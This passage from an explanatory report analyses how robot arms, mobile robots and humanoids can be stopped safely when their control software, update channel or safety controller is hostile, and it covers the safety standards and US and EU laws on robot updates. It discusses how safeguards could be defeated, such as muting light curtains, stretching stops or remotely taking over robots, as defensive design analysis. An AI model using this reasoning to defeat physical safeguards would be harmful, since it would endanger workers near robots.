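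A gate interlock works in a similar way. ISO 14119 (ISO, 2024) defines an interlock as a device that prevents dangerous machine functions under specified conditions, generally while a guard such as a gate is not closed. If someone opens the gate while the arm is running, the interlock triggers a stop. In a switch with "direct opening action", the gate's movement forces the contacts apart through rigid parts instead of relying on a spring, which might be too weak to separate contacts that have stuck together.

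An arm may take longer to stop than a worker takes to reach it. Guard locking therefore keeps the gate locked until the danger has passed. This requires a reliable signal that the arm has stopped, such as one from a timer or an independent speed monitor. If the control software supplied that signal, hostile software could unlock the gate while the arm was still moving. A person locked inside also needs a way to open the gate by hand.

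Trapped-key systems can do the same job with almost no electronics. A worker turns a key to switch off the robot, which frees the key, and then uses it to open the gate. The gate holds the key until someone closes it again, so nobody can restart the robot while the gate is open. Better designs release a second key that the worker carries inside, which prevents a restart if a colleague closes the gate behind them. Hostile software can't turn a key, but the protection also depends on how the switch works. A switch that cuts motor power directly protects the worker in all three cases, but one that only sends a signal to a safety controller could fail in case 3.

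People can defeat interlocks without touching any software. ISO lists everyday objects they might use, including coins, adhesive tape, string and wire, and also counts uncontrolled spare keys as a means of defeat. DGUV includes bypassed safeguards among the causes of robot accidents. In one of its examples, the operator of a welding cell wants to watch the weld under production conditions, but the cell has no mode for this. Adding a safe way to observe the process removes the reason to bypass the gate, and may be more effective than installing a switch that is harder to defeat.

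### Light curtains and laser scanners

A robot cell doesn't need a fence, because safety scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead (Nelson Shea, *Warning! Explicit Content*, 2025).

A light curtain is a row of light beams between two posts. When something blocks a beam, the curtain switches off its outputs and the robot stops. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across an area and times the reflections to measure the distance to objects. The installer draws the zones in which a person should trigger a stop. Those zones are settings that someone could alter, as NIST warned about MiR's scanners.

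Neither device blocks a person's way, so both have to be far enough from the danger for the robot to stop before the person arrives. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the 2024 edition of the standard:

S = K × T + D + Z.

S is the separation distance, K is the speed at which the person approaches, and T is the total time from detection until the danger ends. D allows for how far someone can reach past the device before it detects them. Z covers other uncertainties, such as brakes that weaken with age.

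For hands and arms, K is 2,000 mm/s. If this gives a distance of more than 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, but the result must not fall below 500 mm. With a total stopping time of 0.5 s, the hand speed gives 1,000 mm, so the designer may use the walking speed:

1,600 mm/s × 0.5 s = 800 mm.

If D and Z add 200 mm, the curtain must be at least 1 m from the danger.

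The calculation depends on T, and Pilz says that anyone who measures T must use the highest of ten results. But ten tests with genuine software are weak evidence about case 1. The category 1 stop in the earlier example took 0.5 s in total, but if only a fixed timer ended the braking phase, hostile software could stretch the stop to 0.9 s. A person would then walk 1,440 mm before the arm stopped, so a curtain at the original 800 mm would be 640 mm too close.

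The distance also grows if the system measures it from a moving arm. If the arm in the earlier example is approaching the person at 2 m/s, its stopping distance of 600 mm brings the total to 1,400 mm before allowances. Pilz's formula adds a term in case the arm is still accelerating when the system detects the person. An acceleration of 5 m/s² adds 25 mm over the 0.1 s reaction time.

According to iTeh Standards, ISO 13855 covers people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling. Someone running at 4 m/s covers 2 m in half a second, so a light curtain placed at the standard's distance wouldn't stop the robot arm before they reached it. The standard's distances also don't account for flying objects, which a light curtain can't block.

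Someone who has walked through a light curtain may no longer be blocking any beam. If a person can stand completely inside the protected space, ISO 13855 requires further measures to prevent a restart while they are there. These can include a scanner that covers the floor inside, or a reset button that nobody can reach from within. OSHA describes a technician who cleaned a light sensor's reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its normal program and struck the technician.

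Many cells also need "muting", which switches a light curtain off during part of the robot's cycle, for instance to let a pallet through. If the control software controls muting, in case 1 it could mute the curtain while a person walked in. Separate sensors that recognise the pallet and send their signals directly to the safety controller would make this harder.

### Limits that a safety controller enforces

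A safety controller can also limit an arm's position, speed and force by reading sensors in the joints and stopping the arm when it exceeds a limit. Universal Robots (2019) said that its arms limit their joints only in this way and that the robot standard accepted this in place of mechanical stops. Axelent also accepts it if it reaches at least PL d or SIL 2. Such a limit may be good enough for preventing accidents.

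Unlike steel stops, software can set a boundary around a workbench or a pillar. *News About Changes in Robot Standards* predicted that software limits would be especially welcome where the restricted space has an awkward shape. Dynamic limiting changes the boundary during the work. An arm that serves two tables could move over the left one while a worker loads the right one, and then switch sides. The safety controller needs data on which table is occupied. If that data comes from the control software, hostile software could send the arm to the worker's table without breaking any limit.

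Force limits allow many robot arms to work beside people without a fence. IBF Solutions distinguishes between clamping contact, in which a hand or other body part can't escape, and a push that the person can move away from. ISO 10218-2 contains limits on force and pressure for both. OSHA says designers should avoid or prevent any contact with the face, temples or throat.

OSHA describes two ways to build an arm that meets these limits. One is to make it inherently weak, as with Class I. The other is to use sensors that measure the torque in the joints and safety logic that slows or stops the arm when the force gets too high. Arms that depend on monitoring usually run at much lower speeds and loads than their motors allow. The two types may look the same in a catalogue, down to the rounded edges. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in its standard because only a complete application,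 including the tool and task, can prove suitable for collaborative work.

The energy of a moving arm shows how much can depend on the monitoring. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so 10 kg moving at 0.25 m/s has

½ × 10 × 0.25² = 0.3125 J,

or about 0.3 J. At 2 m/s, the same mass has

½ × 10 × 2² = 20 J,

which is 64 times as much. The slower impact has the energy of 10 kg dropped from 3 millimetres, and the faster one has that of 10 kg dropped from 20 centimetres. Energy alone doesn't predict an injury, since the shape of the tool and the part of the body also matter, but a drop of 20 centimetres onto a hand could plainly break bones.

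Suppose one arm can't exceed 0.25 m/s and another can reach 2 m/s but has a safety controller that holds it to 0.25 m/s. In case 1, either arm can strike a worker with about 0.3 J, plus whatever the second arm gains before its controller reacts. In case 3, the second arm can strike with 20 J, while the first is still limited to about 0.3 J. A hostile update in case 2 has the same effect if it reaches the second arm's safety controller.

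A person can inspect a fence by looking at it, but OSHA notes that built-in safety functions may be visible only as settings on a display, and in case 1 that display may be false. A force limit can also depend on correct data about the robot's load, because an arm that estimates contact force from the torque in its joints has to subtract the load's weight. If the figure for that weight is wrong, the arm can underestimate the force on a person. The safety controller should therefore store the figure itself.

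### The safeguards in the three cases

| Safeguard | Case 1: hostile control software | Case 2: hostile update channel | Case 3: altered safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence outside the maximum space | Works | Works | Works |
| Steel stop rated for the motor's full power | Works | Works | Works |
| Arm that is weak because of its motors and gears | Works, unless the tool is dangerous | The same | The same |
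| Limit switch or gate interlock wired to relays | Works | Works | Works |
| Gate interlock read by a safety controller | Works | Fails if updates can change the controller | May fail |
| Light curtain or scanner | Works if its signals and the braking don't depend on the control software | Fails if updates can change the scanner or controller | May fail |
| Position, speed or force limit in a safety controller | Works if the controller has its own sensor signals | Fails if updates can change the controller | May fail |

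A fence around a smaller restricted space is only as dependable as the stops or software limits that keep the arm inside that space.

### The price of physical limits

The safeguards that hold in all three cases reduce a robot's speed, strength or flexibility. At 250 mm/s, a Class I arm takes 4 s to move a part one metre, while an arm at 2 m/s takes 0.5 s, ignoring acceleration and deceleration. A force of 50 N can't lift much more than 5 kg, including the gripper, so Class I arms suit light assembly better than stacking boxes.

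Fences take up less floor space than light curtains because they can stand closer to the danger zone. For a danger zone 3 m square, a fence 0.2 m away encloses about 12 m². A light curtain 0.8 m away encloses about 21 m², and one placed for the 0.9-second hostile stop encloses about 35 m². But a fence slows down anyone bringing parts in, and it rules out jobs in which a person and a robot work on the same piece.

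Software limits let a company use a fast arm near people. OSHA says it is common to run an arm at high speed when nobody is near and slow it down as someone approaches, so that any contact stays within the force limits. A Class I arm would be slow even when nobody was near it.

A factory can combine the two by setting steel stops once, at the widest range that any of its products needs, and using a tighter software limit for each product. In case 3, hostile software could then move the arm only as far as the stops, and a fence outside them would still protect the people in the aisle.

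## Mobile robots and humanoids, for which a power cut can be dangerous

Fences and steel stops can protect people from a robot arm bolted to the floor because the arm can't leave its place. A bolted arm also has an obvious safe state, a condition it can hold without power and in which it does no new harm. With its motors off and its spring-loaded brakes closed, the arm stays put. A mobile robot, by contrast, stops wherever it is when the power is cut, and a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay standing.

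### Exits, ramps and loads

A robot on four wheels stays upright without power. If the MiR250's control software is hostile (case 1), its safety-rated scanner, speed-dependent protective field and brakes should still stop the robot before it hits somebody, as long as the safety controller gets its signals directly.

The safety controller's limits don't determine where a mobile robot stops. Hostile software could drive the robot slowly to a fire exit and leave it there, and the safety controller would not intervene because the robot had stayed within every limit. A fleet-wide halt could also block an exit by accident. Staff then need a way to release the brakes by hand and push the robot aside, which is harder when it is carrying a 250-kilogram load.

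On a ramp, the brakes have to hold the robot against gravity. Suppose a robot and its load weigh 300 kg and the ramp rises 5 cm per metre. Gravity pulls the robot down the slope with a force of about 300 × 9.81 × 0.05 = 147 N. If the motors lost their torque and the brakes failed, the robot would drop 0.25 m in height over 5 m of ramp and, ignoring friction, reach

√(2 × 9.81 × 0.25) ≈ 2.2 m/s,

which is faster than many people walk.

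A hard stop can also tip or drop the load, so the right reaction depends on the job, and some robots let the owner choose it. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes an emergency unit for a wheeled robot that can stop the wheels, cut power to equipment the owner has added, or switch off the whole robot. The owner chooses by setting small switches on the circuit board. Software can't move those switches, so a hostile update couldn't change this choice.

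ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. The American R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots in three parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself. ANSI, the American standards institute, says the later parts cover fleets of robots and the duties of the company that uses them. The part on users' duties completed the series in September, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

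### The energy of a fall

When a humanoid falls, it releases energy equal to its mass times the acceleration of gravity times the drop in its centre of mass. For a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 m, this is

60 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 410 J.

That is about 20 times the energy of the 10 kg arm moving at 2 m/s in the earlier example, and no motor has to supply it.

Some current humanoids are much heavier. Digit 5, Agility Robotics' newest warehouse humanoid, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). Atlas weighs 90 kg and stands 1.9 m tall, according to its maker, Boston Dynamics (2026). With the same 0.7 m drop, Digit 5 would release about 890 J and Atlas about 620 J. Digit 5 can also carry a 22.7 kg load, which would add about 330 J if it fell from 1.5 m.

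If the robot falls on a person, the floor and its legs absorb some of this energy, and a glancing blow transfers less than a direct one. But someone caught between the robot and the floor can't move away, and may then have 129 kg lying on them.

If a humanoid's joints go limp when the power is cut, its knees fold and its body comes down close to where it stood, but if brakes lock the joints, it can topple stiffly and hit somebody almost two metres away. The top of a uniform 1.81 m pole tipping over from its base hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.81) ≈ 7.3 m/s. Brakes that hold an arm safely in place could therefore make a humanoid's fall worse.

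### How people stop a robot dog

A robot dog is closer to the ground than a humanoid and has four feet, but it also needs its motors to stand. Spot, the Boston Dynamics inspection robot, has a button at the rear that cuts motor power, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*. The stop control on the operator's tablet does the same, according to the Boston Dynamics user guide.

Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes the software stop behind the tablet's button. The customer lists the devices or programs, called endpoints, that must check in with Spot at regular intervals. If an endpoint misses its deadline or refuses permission, Spot turns off its motors. A lost connection therefore stops the robot, as it does with a safety-rated radio stop. But software on the robot has to detect the missing message, so the stop may fail in case 1.

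Customers can also cut Spot's motor power through a wired connection. Boston Dynamics' *Electrical Interface* describes safety circuits that run through the connector for payloads, the equipment mounted on Spot's back. If a payload opens the motor circuit, Spot loses motor power immediately. A customer could probably wire a radio receiver's relay into that circuit to create a remote stop that bypasses the tablet.

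A standing Spot drops when its motors lose power, so Boston Dynamics encourages programmers to choose a stop that lets the robot settle before the power is cut. This gentler stop depends on working control software, which an immediate power cut can work without.

To press the rear button on a misbehaving Spot, a person has to ignore the advice to stay at least 2 m away while the robot is operating. ManualsHive's *Boston Acoustics SPOT User Manual*, a mislabelled copy of a Spot guide, gives this advice because the robot could collide with people or fall on them. The tablet can stop the robot from a safe distance, but hostile software is more likely to defeat the tablet's stop than the button.

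The RBQ, a robot dog from the South Korean company Rainbow Robotics, likewise has a rear button and a remote stop. The company's *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users to allow for a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes. On the Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics, by contrast, the published flaws give an intruder access to the app's emergency stop.

### How people stop a humanoid

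Agility Robotics changed Digit's stop function several times as it moved the robot from the laboratory into warehouses. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost communication with that controller.

Poor reception, which only stops a warehouse robot, could therefore make that version of Digit fall. An intruder might also be able to make it fall by jamming the signal.

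Agility next put a safety controller inside Digit to intervene if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. It also added a pendant for the customer's staff and a category 1 stop. Digit also performs this stop if communication fails. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power during the stop until Digit can stop without falling over. According to Agility Robotics, the emergency stop signal travels over a network protocol for safety messages. Despite these additions, the company kept every Digit at customers' sites behind physical barriers.

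Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September and intends it to work without those barriers. The robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people and stops or sits down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) reports that a supervisor will also be able to stop it with a pendant from FORT Robotics.

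智东西 describes an independent safety controller inside Digit 5, while Claims Journal calls the safety mechanism software-based. Both descriptions can be true, since a programmable safety controller runs software. Neither makes clear whether an ordinary update can change that software. If it can, a hostile update could too.

Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation behind barriers. Those hours are evidence that Digit can do useful work, but only weak evidence that the new detection system will protect a person standing next to the robot. Agility plans to start selling Digit 5 commercially in late 2027.

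Boston Dynamics also relies on detection. The company says Atlas pauses when a person comes within a certain radius, and that it has padding and few places where it could pinch a finger. The safety entry on Atlas's sales sheet lists "fenceless guarding" and "human detection". Neither lets a bystander stop the robot by hand, so a buyer would need to ask about that separately.

| Robot | Hardware stop | Remote or software stop | Effect of a stop |
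|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | Rear button and wired payload circuit | Tablet and other endpoints | Drops, or settles before losing power |
| RBQ | Rear button | Remote stop | May travel about 1 m on flat ground |
| Digit before version 5 | Emergency stop switch | Control pendant | Controlled stop, then power off |
| Digit 5 | Not specified at launch | FORT Robotics pendant | Stops or sits when people are near |
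| Atlas | Not in the sales sheet's safety entry | Not in the sales sheet's safety entry | Pauses when people are near |

### When the suspect software does the balancing

A category 0 stop cuts motor power immediately, so hostile software can no longer move the robot, but a standing humanoid then falls. A category 1 stop can prevent the fall only if the balance software works correctly, and in case 1 people need protection from that software. The flaws in Unitree's G1 show how this could happen, because they exposed the movement computer, which would probably have to carry out a category 1 stop.

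A timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay limits the damage, as it does for a robot arm. Suppose a humanoid 1.8 m tall is walking towards somebody at 1.5 m/s when a stop begins, and the timer allows 2 s for a crouch. A monitor could instead check whether the hips are sinking as they should and cut the power after 0.3 s if they aren't. The table adds the distance walked to the length of the robot's body when it topples. It doesn't include outstretched arms or any forward movement during the fall.

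| Stop | Calculation | Distance within which the robot could hit someone |
|---|---|---|
| Power off at once | 0 + 1.8 | 1.8 m |
| Software walks on until the monitor cuts the power | 0.45 + 1.8 | About 2.3 m |
| Software walks on until the timer cuts the power | 3.0 + 1.8 | 4.8 m |
| Software walks on with no timer or monitor | No end to the walk | No limit |

Like the braking monitor on an arm, this monitor needs its own sensors, in this case for tilt and joint position.

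Hostile software could also deliberately make the robot fall by leaning it too far while somebody is beside it. A safety controller that can only remove power can't prevent the fall, because removing power makes it certain. The software doesn't have to be entirely hostile. Surve and colleagues cite research in which attackers made the gait of four-legged robots unstable with a series of small disturbances.

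### A separate balance controller

A second, much smaller program could be used only to lower the robot to the floor. It would run on the safety controller, read its own sensors and take control of the drives from the main computer when a stop began, so hostile control software would not be involved in the stop. Digit's onboard safety controller is a step toward this, but Agility describes it as intervening when the main system fails and doesn't explain which computer keeps the robot balanced during the stop.

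The second program would have to take over very quickly. In a common simplified model of balance, the robot is a weight on top of a light stick. Its capture point is the place on the floor where it would have to put its foot to come to rest. If nothing corrects a lean, the distance *d* from the foot to the capture point grows as

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ e^(*t*√(*g*/*h*)),

where *d*₀ is the distance at the start, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. For *h* = 0.9 m, √(*g*/*h*) is about 3.3 per second. A distance of 5 cm then grows to 12 cm, roughly where the toes end, in ln(12/5)/3.3 ≈ 0.27 s. From then on, the robot can't recover without taking a step.

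A humanoid walking at 1.5 m/s has to take a step to stop without falling, because its capture point is 1.5/3.3 ≈ 0.45 m ahead of its centre of mass. A program that controls the robot's steps needs data on where the floor is and whether somebody is lying on it. It is therefore far more complicated than a program that compares a speed with a limit, and harder to certify. Hostile software could also put the robot into a position from which no program could recover.

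### Lower, lighter, farther away or on wheels

A robot that crouches before the power goes will fall with less energy. If the 60 kg robot's centre of mass has only 0.15 m left to drop, the fall releases about 88 J instead of 410 J. A robot could also work in a lower posture whenever people were near, so that even an abrupt stop would do less harm. In case 1, the safety controller would have to enforce that posture by measuring the robot's height.

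Shrinking a robot reduces the energy of a fall by more than it reduces the robot's height. Halving every dimension of the 60 kg robot cuts its mass to an eighth, 7.5 kg, and the drop to half, 0.35 m. The fall then releases about 26 J, a sixteenth of the original energy. The documentation for Pupper v3, a small robot dog, lists low weight, limited motor torque and joints that give way among the robot's safety features, along with a stop switch on its back. A robot that small can't do Digit's job of lifting boxes.

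In all three cases, a fence protects people by keeping them at a distance, whatever the robot weighs. It should withstand a falling humanoid better than a fast arm. Axelent mentions fences that have passed impact tests of 2,000 J, more than twice the energy Digit 5 would release in a 0.7 m fall. But fences take up space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, each cell covers about 19 m².

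An open zone around each robot can take more or less room than a cell. With the monitor, the zone has a radius of 2.3 m and covers about 17 m², slightly less than the cell. With only the timer, the radius is 4.8 m and the zone covers about 72 m². The zone moves with the robot, so people can cross the floor when the robot is elsewhere, which a cell doesn't allow. But the zone requires a working detection system, and nobody could keep it clear in a crowded shop.

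A wide, wheeled base avoids most of the problem. If the base can't tip over, a relay can cut the power at once and the robot stays upright. Claims Journal reports that legged humanoids are less predictable and a bigger risk near people than similar wheeled machines. A wheeled robot can't climb stairs, but most warehouse and factory floors are flat. For indoor work near people, wheels seem the better choice until someone shows that a legged robot can lower itself safely without its main software.

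Such evidence would have to come from tests. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most of them on physical safety, including control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls. Fewer deal with cybersecurity, and a deliberate fall involves both. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often a robot's fallback routine succeeds after testers introduce a fault, how long the routine takes, and how fast the hardware interlocks respond.

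Even if a maker ran 300 such tests without a fall, it could say with 95% confidence only that the routine fails less than about once in 100 stops. That figure would apply to random faults, not to hostile software.

### Standards for robots that balance

The International Federation of Robotics reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold worldwide in 2025, compared with 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). The federation lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use.

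A humanoid in a warehouse falls outside the main published ISO standards. ISO 10218 excludes service and consumer robots and, according to the ISO proposal for a new standard, doesn't address the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes robots that balance themselves. ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial settings.

The new standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill this gap. It applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It covers only workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict access, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a shop or home.

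The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. This could matter because the federation says many humanoids still need a person to control them remotely. The draft would presumably cover a robot that sometimes walks by itself. A second part, on complete installations, will follow.

Work on ISO 25785-1 is still at an early stage. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to *Robotics — Part 1*, a listing by the Serbian standards institute (ISS). By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, open for comments from ISO's national members. A public enquiry and a final approval stage normally come before publication. Agility says it is helping to write the standard and a related American technical report, R15.108.

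The revision of ISO 13482 is much further along. The 2014 edition covered personal care robots, but the market has since grown and split into many types of robot, according to BSI, the British standards body. The new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots, including their physical contact with people, but excludes medical robots. ISO registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The draft was still at that stage in June 2026, so the 2014 edition remained in force.

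| Standard | Robots it covers | Important exclusions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installations | Service and consumer robots | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance themselves | Published |
| R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots | Homes and public places | All three parts published by September 2026 |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots | Industrial and medical robots | Final draft in June 2026 |
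| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that need active balance | Homes, public places and robots steered only by a person | Committee draft in June 2026 |

In August, China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including one on the mechanical safety of humanoids and one on their electrical safety. The consultation, which runs until 9 December, is about whether to start work on these standards, so the requirements for stopping a humanoid still have to be written.

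## Laws on robot updates and security

Safety standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Laws governing robot makers have begun to cover software updates, and they treat the update channel as both a danger and a means of repair. In July 2026, the US barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots, partly because someone could take them over remotely. On the same day, it made sure that older models could keep receiving updates. The European Union (EU) requires makers to supply security updates and protect safety software against tampering.

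### The US ban on new models

Most electronic devices need an authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, before anyone may import, market or sell them in the country. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security and refuses new authorisations for anything on it. On 28 July it added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list.

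The FCC acted without assessing the evidence itself, because a group of agencies convened by the White House had sent it a national security determination the day before. *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the law then required the FCC to act. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes the determination's warning that hostile actors could spy on Americans through the robots or "remotely commandeer" them. The determination also lists dependence on insecure over-the-air updates as a weakness, according to another law firm, Cooley (2026).

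Its evidence includes a flaw that let an intruder take over humanoid robots and spread to others nearby. It also includes remote access to thousands of home robots, reportedly up to 7,000. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) places these robots "inside American homes". If this is the DJI Romo case, the figure overstates how many were in American homes, because those vacuums were spread over 24 countries.

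### Which robots it covers

Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) sets out the definition. A covered robot is a mobile machine that meets four conditions:

- it can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground;
- it works at a distance from a human operator, following commands or sensor data;
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station;
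- it has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote commands.

A 1.5 kg robot with a 1 kg dock therefore meets the weight condition. The definition excludes fixed robots, road vehicles, aircraft and medical devices. Of the three example machines, the fenced arm is outside the ban, even though it may be the strongest and can take programs over a network. The ban would cover the same arm on a mobile base.

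On 20 August the FCC changed its rules for power inverters, which it had listed on the same day as the robots. It kept the same robot definition but clarified its guidance. Automated guided vehicles, which follow set paths around a warehouse, may count as covered robots because they too work at a distance from an operator, but vehicles that run only on rails do not count.

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker manufactures it in the US and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The threshold rises to 75% for robots delivered from 2029.

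Suppose a company assembles a humanoid in Ohio from parts that cost $50,000. If American parts account for $30,000 of that cost (60%), the robot counts as foreign-produced. If they account for $35,000 (70%), it counts as domestic through 2028 and as foreign-produced from 2029.

This test doesn't depend on who writes the software. A robot built in Ohio from American parts passes even if engineers abroad control its updates. The list also doesn't cover robot components separately, so a foreign safety controller that accounts for 5% of the component cost can go into a domestic robot, regardless of what its firmware does. A rule in force since 13 October bars some devices with chips from companies on the list, such as Huawei, but it doesn't cover a dishonest component maker that isn't on the list.

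The government asks about software only when a maker applies for an exemption, called a Conditional Approval. The Department of War, which alone decides on applications for robots, asks where the onboard software comes from and which company is responsible for updating it. Makers must apply by 1 January 2028, but the department has no deadline for its answer.

### The waiver for robots already approved

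The ban applies to new models. Shops may keep selling models the FCC has already authorised, and owners may keep using them (FCC fact sheet, 2026).

Since December 2025, FCC rules have excluded equipment on the Covered List from the ordinary procedure for changing an authorised device. Sidley points out that without an exception, a robot approved before 28 July could not have received even a minor security patch. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the day the robots were listed, suspends that exclusion until at least 1 January 2029. It allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including updates that fix flaws, keep the robot working or maintain compatibility with other operating systems.

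All these examples concern keeping an existing robot usable. It is less clear whether the waiver also covers an update that gives a robot new abilities, such as a new AI model for handling boxes. The difference could matter because many makers put repairs and new features in the same file.

The waiver does not cover hardware changes, though some security repairs need them, such as replacing a chip that holds an outdated signature key in read-only memory. In October the FCC allowed hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* identifies Intel as the company that received a waiver, for factory robots made abroad.

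On 22 July, six days before it listed robots, the FCC proposed making the exception for updates permanent, and it took comments until September, according to Pillsbury (2026). It asked whether continued updates had any drawbacks for national security and tentatively concluded that they would add no risk. The permanent rules were still pending in late October.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the determination. If a foreign maker might commandeer its robots, an update would be one of the easiest ways to do it, and the waiver allows updates to every robot already in use. The FCC's procedure also doesn't check what an update does to a robot's movements. It classifies changes by whether they worsen the technical characteristics that the maker reported for its authorisation. A change that doesn't worsen them generally needs no filing, so a maker could release a malicious update without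 the FCC seeing it.

Blocking updates would probably be worse. Known flaws would stay open to every intruder, while a hostile maker could have hidden its code in the robot before selling it, or could break the rule and send the update anyway. The waiver is sensible for robots that people already own, but with it the US measure gives those people no protection in case 2, a hostile update channel.

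### How much of the ban is protectionism

The charge that the ban protects American manufacturers from competition has a lot of support, including from people who favor the policy. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* defends the listing mainly as a security measure but welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates.

Applicants for an exemption must describe how they will move production to the US, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment, and report on their progress every quarter. Moving production to the US does not stop an intruder from taking over a robot through a server.

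The ban also covers far more countries than the evidence does. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes that it applies to robots from allied countries, but Squire Patton Boggs finds that the evidence is largely specific to China. Reuters has reported that the government is expected to exempt many suppliers from outside China. If it does, the ban will match the evidence more closely, but those suppliers will still have had to offer investment in return for permission to sell.

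The security case has some merit, however. The flaws were real, and American authorities can inspect a domestic company or take it to court more easily than a foreign one. Acting before a country depends on foreign robots is also cheaper than removing them later. The determination cites a Chinese law on disclosing security flaws, which affects who learns of a flaw before the maker has fixed it.

Even so, where a robot is made is a poor guide to whether it has the flaws that the determination describes. A maker with a factory in Ohio could make the same permission error as DJI. Models with known flaws can stay on sale if the FCC had already authorised them, and the rule doesn't stop the federal government from buying foreign robots. In July the House of Representatives passed a separate bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries. The listing is well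 designed to build an American robot industry, but it does little to protect somebody standing next to a robot, because it doesn't require stop buttons, safety controllers or signed updates.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The EU sets requirements for the machine itself, wherever it comes from. Regulation 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive that didn't mention deliberate attacks. As corrected after its adoption, the Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. EU product law applies to each individual machine, not only to the model, so a robot with an old design must meet the new requirements if its maker first places it on the market after that date.

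Section 1.1.9 of the safety requirements in Annex III covers protection against corruption. Plugging in another device, or connecting to one remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety-relevant software is installed on it, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in that software or its configuration.

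Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after the sale. This log must remain available for five years after the upload so that authorities can check whether the machine complies.

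These rules cover case 1, hostile control software, quite well when the attacker is an outsider. A password printed in a manual, like the one in MiR's older robots, would be hard to defend as adequate protection. The Regulation also forbids changes to safety settings that could create a hazard, whether made by operators or by the machine as it learns. For example, a learned model must not be able to raise its own speed limit.

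However, the Regulation prescribes results and leaves the design to the maker. A safety controller that the main computer can't rewrite is the most obvious way to comply, but a maker could argue that a well-protected program on the main computer is enough. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works at all times, but the stop doesn't have to use a circuit without software. Machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk are exempt from this requirement, and the maker of a humanoid that falls when its power goes off might try to claim the exemption.

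The log is more useful to investigators than to the person beside the robot. After case 3, in which a safety controller was altered, it could show when somebody loaded a different program, as long as the altered controller didn't write the log itself. After case 2, it would show an official release with the expected version number.

The words "third parties" exclude the manufacturer, which is the most difficult attacker to guard against. The manufacturer also assesses the risks and, for most robots, declares that its own product complies. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, which may include some systems for detecting people. But that body examines the version it receives and can't know what updates the manufacturer will send later.

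### What the listing of ISO 10218 gives a manufacturer

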